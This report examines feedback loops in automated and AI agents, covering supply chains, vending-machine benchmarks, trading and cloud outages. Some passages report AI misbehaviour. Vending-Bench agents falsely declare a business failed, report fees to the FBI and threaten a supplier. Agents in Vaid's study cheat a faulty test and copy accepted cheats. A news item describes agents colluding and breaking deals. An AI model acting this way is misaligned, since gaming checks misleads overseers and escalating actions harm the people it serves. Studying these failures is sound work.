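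Self-conditioning is a reinforcing loop with no delay. With a gain of 0.8, for example, a model that errs on 2% of turns when its history is clean would drift towards an error rate of 10%.

Turning on reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models. At turn 100, they were as accurate when their earlier answers were all wrong as when they were all right. This may be because their training rewards correct answers rather than likely text, or because the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fresh. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, a harness that keeps earlier reasoning could bring the problem back.

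Models without reasoning also did better when they could see only the most recent turns. That works here because the model needs only the last total. An ordering agent that could not see last week's order would miss part of its supply line, so the same fix could cause the delay problem. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers was less useful. The checks filled the available context, and some reasoning models made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

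Self-conditioning in its pure form probably has little effect on the strongest current models, because they reason before they answer. The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that repeats a failed action may just have a bad plan, and the researchers acknowledge that deciding which steps count as correct is a matter of judgement.

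### A delivery that was due this morning

Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested agents in *Vending-Bench*, a simulation built by their company, Andon Labs, in which a model runs a vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day, finds suppliers and orders goods by email, sets prices, and tells a second agent to fill the machine. Goods arrive a few days after the order, and the model is notified by email. Each model ran the simulation five times.

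Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth, $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run made no sales and ended at $476. Every model had runs that failed, and the failures usually began when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. The supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The goods came later in the day, so the helper reported an error.

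In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure, when a person would have checked again that evening. When the daily $2 fee continued, it reported it to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then emailed the supplier every day and shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second.

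In these runs, a misread delay led the agents to take a false conclusion as fact and build on it for hundreds of messages, rather than order the same goods repeatedly, as the diner does. This looks more like self-conditioning than delayed feedback, but nobody tested that by rerunning the simulation with the false conclusion deleted. Backlund and Petersson looked for a link with memory. Agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (pieces of text) of their history, and the day this window filled up was only weakly correlated with the day sales stopped (0.17 across nine models). In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger windows did worse.

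The most profitable run contains a fault closer to the one Sterman described. When the machine ran low, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to order new goods instead of using the stock it already had in storage, so its stock kept growing. This over-ordering did not show in the score, because net worth included unsold goods at their wholesale price.

The successor to Vending-Bench scores agents only on the money they have left after a simulated year. It also adds delayed and failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Newer models earn far more. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 in a contest against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, but that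 estimate is for an agent without rivals. The final balance also doesn't show whether the agents have stopped misreading delivery dates or still misread them but now recover.

### Teams that pass errors along

One precaution is to have several agents work on a task, so that one can catch another's mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models and giving teams and single agents the same total number of steps. The table shows the paper's error-amplification factor for each kind of team, how much extra text the team generated, and how its success rate compared with a single agent's on two of the benchmarks.

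| Team | Error factor | Extra text | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent agents, answers joined at the end | 17.2 | 58% | +57% | −70% |
| Agents that debate with each other | 7.8 | 263% | +75% | −42% |
| Coordinator, plus some debate | 5.1 | 515% | +73% | −39% |
| Coordinator that directs the others | 4.4 | 285% | +81% | −50% |

The factor of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, judging by the text the agents generate. It can't mean seventeen times as many wrong answers, since single agents already failed 53% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues also compare the rates of failed tasks, and those factors are only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents, for example, failed 63% of tasks, 1.2 times as many as single agents.

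These results show errors accumulating rather than feeding back. Independent agents never read each other's work, so one agent's mistake can't mislead another, but it still reaches the final answer because nobody checks it. A coordinator that reads the work before combining it can stop some mistakes, which fits its lower factor.

The factor is a poor guide to results, however. It did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams (p = 0.66), and the coordinated team did worse at planning than two teams with higher factors. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), which studies how errors combine when agents split up a task, adds that this analysis doesn't separate the size of a task from the design of the team.

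### Copying an accepted shortcut

Agents that do read each other's work can pick up bad habits from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, one of which could be passed only by giving a wrong answer. An honest agent could fail that test or report it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it.

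When working alone, agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but the code stayed in the record, 34% of the agents who read it still cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

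This loop also reinforces itself, since every copied cheat becomes an example for others, but it runs through the shared record rather than one agent's history. Cleaning up a single agent's context would leave the examples in place for everyone else. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record had already marked as accepted. Checking work is therefore more useful before the system approves it than afterwards.

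Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%. Models also differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

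### Selling at the same time

Agents that follow similar rules and watch the same numbers can act alike without copying each other. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Some sell when prices become more volatile, and others halve their client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%. Both rules protect the individual client, but sales push prices down and make them more volatile, which can trigger further sales.

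In a simplified version, Kohli shows that the feedback multiplies an initial fall by 1/(1 − gain), so a gain of 0.5 doubles it.

The gain in the full simulation was far below that level. Even in a harsher variant, where all agents used these selling rules and prices fell in direct proportion to sales, the estimated gain reached only 0.06, which would make a fall in prices about 6% larger. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from many agents selling at once in response to the same outside event. But the estimate is based on average reactions to the previous day's prices, so it may understate the feedback in a crash.

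When agents managed 5% of the market, their trading pushed prices down by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods, and by at least 2.2% when they managed 15%. Agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused falls roughly 1.5 to 2 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser, which used the same stock assessments but reviewed each client once a month on a staggered schedule.

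Kohli also replayed real crashes. In the 2020 crash, simulated shares fell about 40% without the agents, and agents with a tenth of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents made the fall slightly smaller because they sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom.

The simulation also compares remedies. The percentages below show how much each changed the fall in the worst 1% of five-day periods, with agents managing 5% of the market.

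| Change | Effect on the fall |
| --- | --- |
| Ten equally popular AI models instead of one dominant model | no measurable change |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping the agents' combined trades on heavy days | −35% |
| Giving agents different risk thresholds and settings | −52% |
| Slower trades, the cap and different settings together | −63% |

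Using different AI models didn't help, because the agents' opinions mostly move money from one stock to another. A market-wide fall requires them to sell stocks in general, and the risk rules make them do that whatever model they use. Diversity did limit the harm from a single corrupted model. False bad news pushed the market down by 1.05% when fed to a model with 80% of the users, and by 0.19% when fed to a model with 10%. When every model received the same false news, the market fell by 1.2% to 1.3%, whether one model dominated or ten shared the users equally.

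The best remedy also depended on the selling rule. When all agents sold in response to volatility, varying their settings reduced the fall by 65% and slower trading reduced it by 19%. When all agents sold after losses, slower trading reduced the fall by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Slower trading breaks up a sudden sale of half a portfolio, but it doesn't change the volatility that the agents respond to.

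The simulation's main gap is that it leaves out other investors buying when the agents sell, or selling before they do. Real language-model agents might also override a selling rule, which the simulated agents cannot do.

### A town that hardly reacted

The 100 language-model agents in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) had the opposite fault. They operated in a simulated version of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, where they worked shifts, bought food and, in some cases, owned businesses whose prices and wages they could change. Most runs covered two simulated weeks.

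The busy runs had 12 times as many tourists arriving per hour as the quiet ones. Business revenue was 4.6 times as high in the busy runs, but total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Wages were therefore 20% of revenue in the busy runs, compared with 90% in the quiet ones. The owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 prices on their menus, whether the town was busy or quiet.

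Agents also kept nearly all the money they received directly. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees to 20 agents chosen at random. Thirteen days later, these agents still held 97% of it. People typically spend between 20% and 50% of such a windfall.

Under Sterman's rule, these owners had an adjustment fraction close to zero. Like a beer-game agent that always orders the same amount, they would pass a test that checks only for growing swings. None of the remedies for amplification would help them, and limits on the size or frequency of changes would make things worse.

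It is less clear why the owners did so little. Agents called the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls, and the town's design already made menu prices slow to change. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but have not tried this.

The agents also seem to have ignored clear feedback from the tool they used to invite others to talk. Their invitations failed 97% of the time, usually because the simulation limits how many conversations an agent can join. The error message gave this reason, but the agents kept sending invitations at the same rate. Delayed feedback and imitation don't explain this, because the errors came immediately and the agents had no one to copy.

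Most of these results come from one model, Qwen3.8-27B. When Regmi and colleagues replaced it with gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they compared changed, and median wealth fell by 23%. Removing the agents' memory, by contrast, had no detectable effect on the economy. Another model might therefore react more strongly to a busy season, or overreact to it.

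## Data from companies and automated stock systems

Most beer-game teams, whether people or language models, amplified the variation in the orders they received. Published figures suggest that real companies amplify it less often and much less strongly, and that many retailers reduce it.

### How many companies amplify demand

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) looked for amplification in monthly data on US industries. It counted an industry as amplifying if the flow of goods into it varied more than its sales. Wholesale industries amplified, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Demand was also not much more volatile for manufacturers than for retailers, although it should be if swings in demand grow at each step from retailer to manufacturer.

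An industry can look steady when its companies are not, because their swings may cancel out. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, therefore studied individual companies, using the quarterly accounts of 4,297 listed US firms (4,689 according to the abstract) from 1974 to 2008. The accounts don't list orders, so Bray and Mendelson calculated what each company must have bought or made. If a company sells goods that cost it $100 million and its inventory grows by $10 million, it must have acquired $110 million worth. They compared the variance of this figure with the variance of the cost of goods sold.

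By this measure, 65% of the companies amplified demand. On average, the variance of goods acquired was 15.8% higher than the variance of goods sold, and at the median company it was 6.7% higher. These figures correspond to bullwhip ratios of about 1.16 and 1.07, compared with about 1.8 per tier in Sterman's beer games. The ratios varied widely, however. Teradyne, which makes test equipment for electronics, had a ratio of 1.64, while general merchandise retailers averaged 0.73.

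The method counts goods that arrived rather than goods ordered. If a buyer orders 100 units during a shortage and gets 40, only the 40 appear in the accounts. The method therefore misses phantom orders, and orders may vary more than these figures show.

Bias could also make the ratio too high. A company can't sell what it doesn't have, so sales may vary less than demand. Bray and Mendelson checked for this by comparing periods that began with different amounts of stock. Amplification was 24.3% when stock was highest and 13.3% when it was lowest, the reverse of what this bias would produce.

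### Seasonal demand

A toy shop knows that sales will rise in December and can start stocking up in September. Its purchases then rise earlier and less steeply than its sales, so it reduces the variation it passes to suppliers. It may still overreact to unexpected changes in demand. The table separates the two effects in Bray and Mendelson's data. Each figure is a percentage of the total variance of demand, and a negative figure means that companies reduced variation. The parts don't add up exactly to the totals because of how the study handled outliers.

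| Sector | Companies | Overall | Unpredictable changes | Regular seasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 602 | −3.2 | +8.3 | −12.5 |
| Wholesale | 339 | +17.8 | +20.2 | −3.6 |
| Manufacturing | 3,161 | +19.6 | +22.2 | −3.9 |
| Resource extraction | 195 | +10.0 | +11.3 | −1.8 |
| All | 4,297 | +15.8 | +19.6 | −5.0 |

Retailers as a group amplified the part of demand they couldn't predict, but they did not amplify demand overall (the −3.2 is statistically indistinguishable from zero).

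Strong seasonal swings in sales can hide a large overreaction to other changes in demand. Suppose that regular seasons account for nine-tenths of the variance in a shop's sales, and that the shop triples the variance of the rest when it places orders. If it passes on the seasonal variance unchanged, its bullwhip ratio is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. If it cuts the seasonal variance by a third, the ratio is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the shop appears to dampen demand even though it still triples the non-seasonal variance.

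Whether seasonality is included explains much of the disagreement about how common demand amplification is. According to Bray and Mendelson, 39 of the 75 industries that Cachon and colleagues studied amplified demand when seasonality was included, and 61 did when it was excluded. The second count is probably the better guide to how agents respond to disturbances, since suppliers can prepare for predictable seasonal peaks.

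Pooling companies into industries makes seasonal swings a larger share of the variation in the data. Toy shops' sales all peak in December, so adding them together preserves the peak, while one shop's unexpected rise offsets another's fall. When Bray and Mendelson pooled the companies in their sample, average amplification fell from 15.8% for individual companies to 5.5% for narrowly defined industries, 1.2% for broader ones and −1.7% for the broadest.

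### Monthly and quarterly totals

Adding up orders over time can also hide amplification. For example, when agents all order at the same time, the daily spikes disappear from weekly totals. Totals can also make a company that smooths its orders look like one that amplifies them, as in this invented example.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Variance of weekly figures | Variance of two-week totals |
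| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 10 | 30 | 14 | 34 | 104 | 16 |
| Orders | 18 | 18 | 26 | 26 | 16 | 64 |

The bullwhip ratio is 0.15 when measured weekly and 4 when measured fortnightly, because the company smooths out weekly changes but overreacts to the slower rise in sales. Both ratios are correct, but the weekly one matters more to a supplier that plans its deliveries by the week, and the fortnightly one to a supplier deciding how much to produce over a longer period.

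Ma, Huo and Duan (2024), in *Effects of time aggregation, product aggregation, and seasonality in measuring bullwhip ratio*, give the general rule that using period totals lowers the ratio if a company amplifies more within periods than between them, and raises it if the reverse is true. This is because the total variance is the variance within each period plus the variance between period averages, and period totals keep only the second part.

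Studies of real data find that adding up data has different effects, as the rule suggests. Yao, Duan and Huo (2020), cited by Ma and colleagues, studied daily data from a large Chinese supermarket chain and found that ratios fell when they added up figures across days or stores. Bray and Mendelson found little change when they converted the US industry data from monthly to quarterly totals, with average amplification rising from 11.1% to 12.6%.

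Even monthly figures are too coarse to show the order swings of many automated agents. The corner shop's 11-day cycle of overordering would largely cancel out in a quarterly account. More detailed data tend to show more amplification, and *Operations & Supply Chain Management* concludes that amplification "appears almost inevitable" for individual products. The modest average amplification in company accounts is therefore weak evidence that a fast ordering agent would be stable.

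### Delays, computers and the pandemic

Companies with long lead times tend to amplify more, and companies with predictable seasons tend to amplify less, according to *Supply chain cash-flow bullwhip effect* (2024). Both findings fit the theory, but they are associations. A company with long lead times may also sell unusual products or buy from less reliable suppliers, and either could explain the greater amplification.

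Bray and Mendelson found that average amplification fell by a third between 1974–1994 and 1995–2008. They split the data at 1995 because the price of information technology began to fall faster around then. Better software may have helped, but much else in American business changed over those decades. The comparison also covers only the 492 companies with enough data from both periods.

About half of the amplification came from changes in demand that became predictable less than three months ahead, but 30% came from changes that were predictable more than nine months ahead, so faster information would not have removed all of it. Bray and Mendelson estimated these shares from past accounts and could not see the companies' own forecasts, so managers may have noticed the changes earlier or later than the estimates suggest.

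In *Impact of COVID-19 on The Bullwhip Effect Across U.S. Industries*, Saricioglu, Erol Genevois and Cedolin (2025) found that the pandemic significantly increased amplification across American manufacturing, wholesale and retail, but that industries responded differently. They suggest that these differences came from the structure of each supply chain. The effect of ordering decisions is hard to isolate because demand shifted, deliveries slowed and goods ran short at the same time.

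Company data can show how common and how large amplification is, but they rarely identify its cause. A company whose purchases vary more than its sales may have forgotten about orders it had already placed but not received, or it may have bought in bulk to get a discount. Purchases made for the sensible reasons that Lee and colleagues describe look much the same in quarterly accounts as purchases made by mistake.

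### When the stock record is wrong

Automatic ordering software depends on the company's own figures being correct, because it reads a stock record instead of checking the shelf. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Differences between stores accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in errors, so a few badly run stores can't explain the problem.

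Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, compared about 140,000 records with physical counts in 11 British supermarkets, and again about 65% were wrong. The record was too high for 39% of products and too low for 25%. The errors averaged about six units in either direction.

If the stock record is too low, the software orders goods the store doesn't need, though the surplus is at least visible on the shelf. If the record is too high, the software orders too late or not at all.

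Theft makes stock records too high because nobody scans a stolen item. Cashiers also scan one yoghurt twice when a customer buys two flavours, which makes the record for that flavour too low and the other too high. Corrections can introduce errors too. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study of a US government supply facility, where the correction procedures caused about 80% of the discrepancies.

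Rekik and colleagues also found larger errors for products that stores kept in larger quantities or restocked more often. An agent that orders too much may therefore make its own records less reliable, although the association doesn't prove that it does.

### How automatic ordering stops

Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, simulated a year in which nobody corrects a store's stock record. In the simulation, customers want about 10 units a day, and delivery takes three days. The software orders 50 units whenever recorded stock plus goods on order falls to 41 or below. Without theft, the store misses only 0.5% of sales.

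The stock record still counts stolen units. At first this does little harm, because customers buy about 30 units while a delivery is on its way, which leaves 11 to spare. Once more than about 11 units have been stolen, the shelf starts to run out before each delivery arrives. The gap between the record and the shelf keeps growing, so each order comes later and the shelf stays empty for longer.

Eventually the orders stop. The table picks up the story when 41 units have gone missing.

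| Event | Units on shelf | Units in record | Software's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shelf runs out | 0 | 41 | Orders 50 |
| The delivery arrives | 50 | 91 | None needed |
| Customers buy 49 and a thief takes one | 0 | 42 | No order |
| A month passes | 0 | 42 | No order |

The record is now one unit too high to trigger an order. Only a sale could lower it, but there is nothing to sell, so the system gets no feedback that would correct the error, and the shelf stays empty until a person steps in.

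When thieves took the equivalent of 1% of demand, the store failed to meet 17% of demand over the year. Most of this shortfall probably came from late orders, since thefts at this rate average fewer than 37 units a year and ordering stops only after 42 are stolen. With theft at 2.4%, ordering stopped well before the end of the year and the store failed to meet more than half of demand. Kang and Gershwin cite a survey that put undetected losses at European retailers at about 1% of sales, so the 1% rate is realistic, though many shops count their stock more than once a year.

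Faster delivery makes this failure worse. With instant delivery and 1% theft, ordering stopped after an average of 95 days, and about three-quarters of the year's demand went unmet. With a two-day delay, ordering stopped after 349 days. A shop with fast deliveries can let its stock run lower before reordering, so fewer missing units can keep the recorded stock above the reorder point. A company that shortens its delays to prevent oscillation may therefore need more accurate records.

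Order variance does not reveal this failure, because once ordering stops, orders are zero every day and so do not vary. To the supplier, the product appears to have no demand. If the ordering agent also forecasts demand from recent sales, it may infer the same and lower its stock target, even though sales fell because it failed to order.

Rekik and colleagues tested the effect of correcting stock records in two similar city-centre shops. Both had a full stock count, and about six months later only one was counted again. Over the next two months sales fell in both shops, but by less in the one with the second count. The difference was about 11% of sales, all of it among products whose records had overstated the stock, as one would expect if the second count had restarted stalled orders.

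That result is only suggestive, because it comes from one pair of shops and the analysis by type of error doesn't adjust for how well each group of products sold before the count. Products whose records were too high tended to have higher sales across the 11 stores, so part of the difference between the groups may have existed before the count. DeHoratius and Raman had earlier estimated by simulation that stalled orders cost about 1% of sales, though they thought the true loss was higher.

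None of these studies tested language-model agents. Such an agent might do better than a fixed rule if it can see the sales history. In Kang and Gershwin's model, the chance of a day without demand is less than one in a million, so even one day without a sale is strong evidence of an empty shelf. But the agent would have to suspect that the stock record is wrong, rather than assume that demand has fallen. The vending-machine agents that took an expected delivery date as proof of delivery suggest that it might not.

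## Incidents and field trials of automated agents

Company accounts rarely show why a firm's purchases swing, but investigators can sometimes trace a single failure step by step. The best-documented cases involve software that follows fixed rules rather than language models.

### A router that stopped counting

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

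The fault was in a router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges until it has traded the full amount. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used to count the shares traded and stop once the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

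In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers to prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the programme opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth the switch started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

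The router then kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 for each customer order. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

In terms of Sterman's rule, the router's supply-line weight was zero. The router also didn't count arrivals, so no number of completed trades could stop it, whereas the diner stops ordering when the first plate arrives. The router's error grew steadily instead of multiplying, and became so large because the router made about 1,500 trades a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

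Knight's safeguards had similar gaps. Unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Some trading groups had their own limits, but these also ignored the supply line because they left out outstanding orders. Staff watched the firm's positions on a screen that didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's system also sent employees 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but staff generally didn't read messages of that type.

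In one attempted repair, Knight employees removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because new orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. The router had no automatic halt, so the trading continued until Knight stopped sending orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

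### Two booksellers and a $23 million book

A price escalation between two pricing programs in 2011 took much longer and did far less damage. The biologist Michael Eisen watched it happen after his laboratory tried to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that two sellers on Amazon offered new copies, the cheaper one for $1,730,045.91.

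Once a day, the first seller's program set its price to 0.9983 times the second seller's. Some hours later, the second seller's program raised its own price to 1.270589 times the first's. The gain per round is therefore

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

and prices double in about three rounds. When Eisen's laboratory found the book, the dearer copy cost about $2.2 million. Ten rounds at this gain bring it to $23.7 million, which is the peak that Eisen recorded.

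Each rule makes some sense on its own. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen suspects that the second didn't own the book and would have had to buy the first seller's copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin. But each program treated the other's price as information about the market, when that price mostly reflected its own. A lower gain wouldn't have fixed this. If the first seller had undercut by more than about 21%, the gain would have been below 1 and both prices would have fallen towards zero. Neither rule referred to anything outside the loop, such as what the book had cost.

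The rise ended when somebody noticed, and the day after the peak the first seller's price dropped to $106.23. The second seller's program then lowered its price to $134.97. Climbing from $134.97 to the peak takes about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day. If the programs had updated every minute, the climb would have taken less than an hour. The inflated prices would have done harm only if somebody had paid them, and Eisen doesn't report a sale.

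### How retries keep a system overloaded

In a data centre, by contrast, every pass through a loop uses up capacity. A program that gets no answer from a service usually sends its request again. This helps if the first request was lost, but if the service is merely slow, the second request joins the first in the queue and slows the service further. Engineers call the result a retry storm. It has the same cause as the diner's surplus dinners, which is repeating a request without accounting for the one already on its way.

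Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. Its clients wait one second for an answer and then try again, up to three more times. The service freezes for two seconds. When it resumes, 2,400 requests are waiting, of which 800 are repeats. The service works through them in order but reaches each one more than a second after it arrived, when the client has stopped waiting. Because every answer is too late, clients send each request four times, so the load rises to 3,200 requests a second and the queue keeps growing after the freeze is over.

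The service can no longer handle the 800 requests a second it handled easily before. Because each request arrives four times, the queue begins to shrink only once operators cut new requests below 250 a second. Restarting the service to empty the queue isn't enough by itself, since the waiting clients would all retry within a second and refill it.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls this kind of breakdown a metastable failure, in which a trigger overloads a system and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. The service in the example is safe from this below 250 requests a second. Above that level it is vulnerable, though it may run for years without trouble. A freeze of half a second would do no lasting harm even at 800 requests a second, because the service would answer every request in time and then catch up.

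Operators often choose to run in the vulnerable range because it's cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, which stores recent answers, deals with 90% of requests, the system can handle 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

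Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that were metastable or plausibly so. Retries sustained more than half of them. In over 55% of cases, operators recovered by directly reducing load, for instance by refusing requests. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common. Huang and colleagues also describe a failure at Twitter in which the loop reduced capacity instead of adding work, because an overloaded service spent more of its time clearing out its own memory.

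Brooker (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues' view that the root cause of such a failure is the feedback loop rather than the trigger. In the example, an engineer could fix whatever froze the service for two seconds, but a two-second freeze from any other cause would bring it down again.

### The cloud outages of 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had a major outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers repaired the original fault in less than three hours, but the outage lasted fourteen and a half. The table shows the main stages, in Pacific time.

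| Start | Failure | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:48 pm | A central database loses its internet address | Engineers restored the address by 2:25 am |
| 2:25 am | Attempts to reconnect servers expire and pile up | Engineers limited new work and restarted machines from 4:14 am; all servers were back by 5:28 am |
| 5:28 am | Network settings reach new servers late | Engineers reduced the load; delays were normal by 10:36 am |
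| 5:30 am | Health checks remove working servers | Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am |

The original fault began when a program acted on an outdated check. Three copies of the program kept the database's address up to date by applying plans that another program wrote. Before applying a plan, each copy checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. One copy ran so slowly that another applied a much newer plan before it finished. The slow copy's check was no longer correct, and it overwrote the newer plan with its old one. A clean-up step then deleted the old plan, which left the database without an address.

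During this failure, AWS also lost track of many of its physical servers. The system that manages them has to renew a lease on each server every few minutes, and it needed the database to do so. When the database came back, the system tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that renewals expired before it could complete them, and it queued further attempts. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the system still made no progress after the trigger had gone. AWS had no established procedure for it, and nearly two hours passed before engineers limited the incoming work and began the restarts that cleared the queues.

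AWS had put new servers into service before their network settings arrived, so some health checks failed even though the servers were sound. Software took these servers out of use, brought them back when the next check succeeded, and then took them out again. This cycle put extra load on the health-check system, which slowed down and began moving traffic away from whole zones, taking more working capacity out of use. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity the software can remove when health checks fail.

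Google's cloud services had an outage on 12 June 2025 when a program that checks every request to them read a new policy with blank fields and crashed worldwide. Within 40 minutes, engineers had switched off the part of the program that failed, and smaller regions began to recover. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report for the ticketing company's customers.

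In some larger regions, however, the many copies of the program restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. Google had not made them wait for random, increasing intervals between attempts, a technique called backoff. The slowest region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, while engineers limited how many copies could start at once and sent some of the traffic to other databases. The cause resembles order batching, in that each copy made a reasonable request but the crash had put them all on the same schedule. Google doesn't say whether the region would have recovered without help, so this may have been a metastable failure or just a slow recovery.

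An overload can also spread without reinforcing itself. Google Cloud (2026) describes a power failure in October 2026 that shut down one zone of a British region. Software redirected the work to neighbouring zones, which ran short of capacity. Engineers readmitted traffic to the damaged zone gradually so that the backlog didn't arrive all at once.

### What public reports leave out

Public incident reports are a poor guide to how often automated loops fail. AWS promises a public summary only after events with broad and significant impact, and has listed 18 since 2011. A loop that settles after a minute, or that an engineer catches early, is not listed. Amazon employees write in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025) that metastable failures are rare and that automatic safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of faults in the public cloud. Huang and colleagues nevertheless attribute at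 least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failures. Both can be right, because a rare type of fault may still cause a large share of the worst outages.

It is also hard to tell whether better safeguards would have prevented these failures. The SEC argues that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented Knight's losses, which is plausible because the technician had missed a whole server. Google's claim that a gradual release would have exposed its bug during testing is harder to judge. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) points out that the bug caused no trouble for two weeks after Google released the code. The bug needed an unusual policy to trigger it, and an outsider can't know whether Google's testers would have tried one.

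Experiments can fill part of this gap because, unlike Knight's 45-minute failure, they can be repeated. Huang and colleagues built three small applications in which they could trigger metastable failures on purpose, so other researchers can reproduce the same failure with and without a proposed remedy.

### Project Vend

Few loop failures by language-model agents in real businesses are well documented, and those few are small. Most of the detail comes from a handful of shops set up by Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first shop, which the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The agent chose the products, set the prices and asked Andon Labs' staff to restock a small fridge.

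Restocking, the part of the job most like the beer game, went fairly well: the agent kept track of its stock and ordered more when it ran low. It lost money mainly through its prices. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent bought a large number and sold them for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. The low prices may have increased demand for the cubes, in which case the agent, like the milk agent, was partly responding to demand it had created. This is only a guess, because Anthropic doesn't report how requests changed with the price.

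More often, the agent reacted too little. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. When an employee questioned a staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, the agent said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Like the business owners in the simulated Nepali town, it needed to respond more to feedback.

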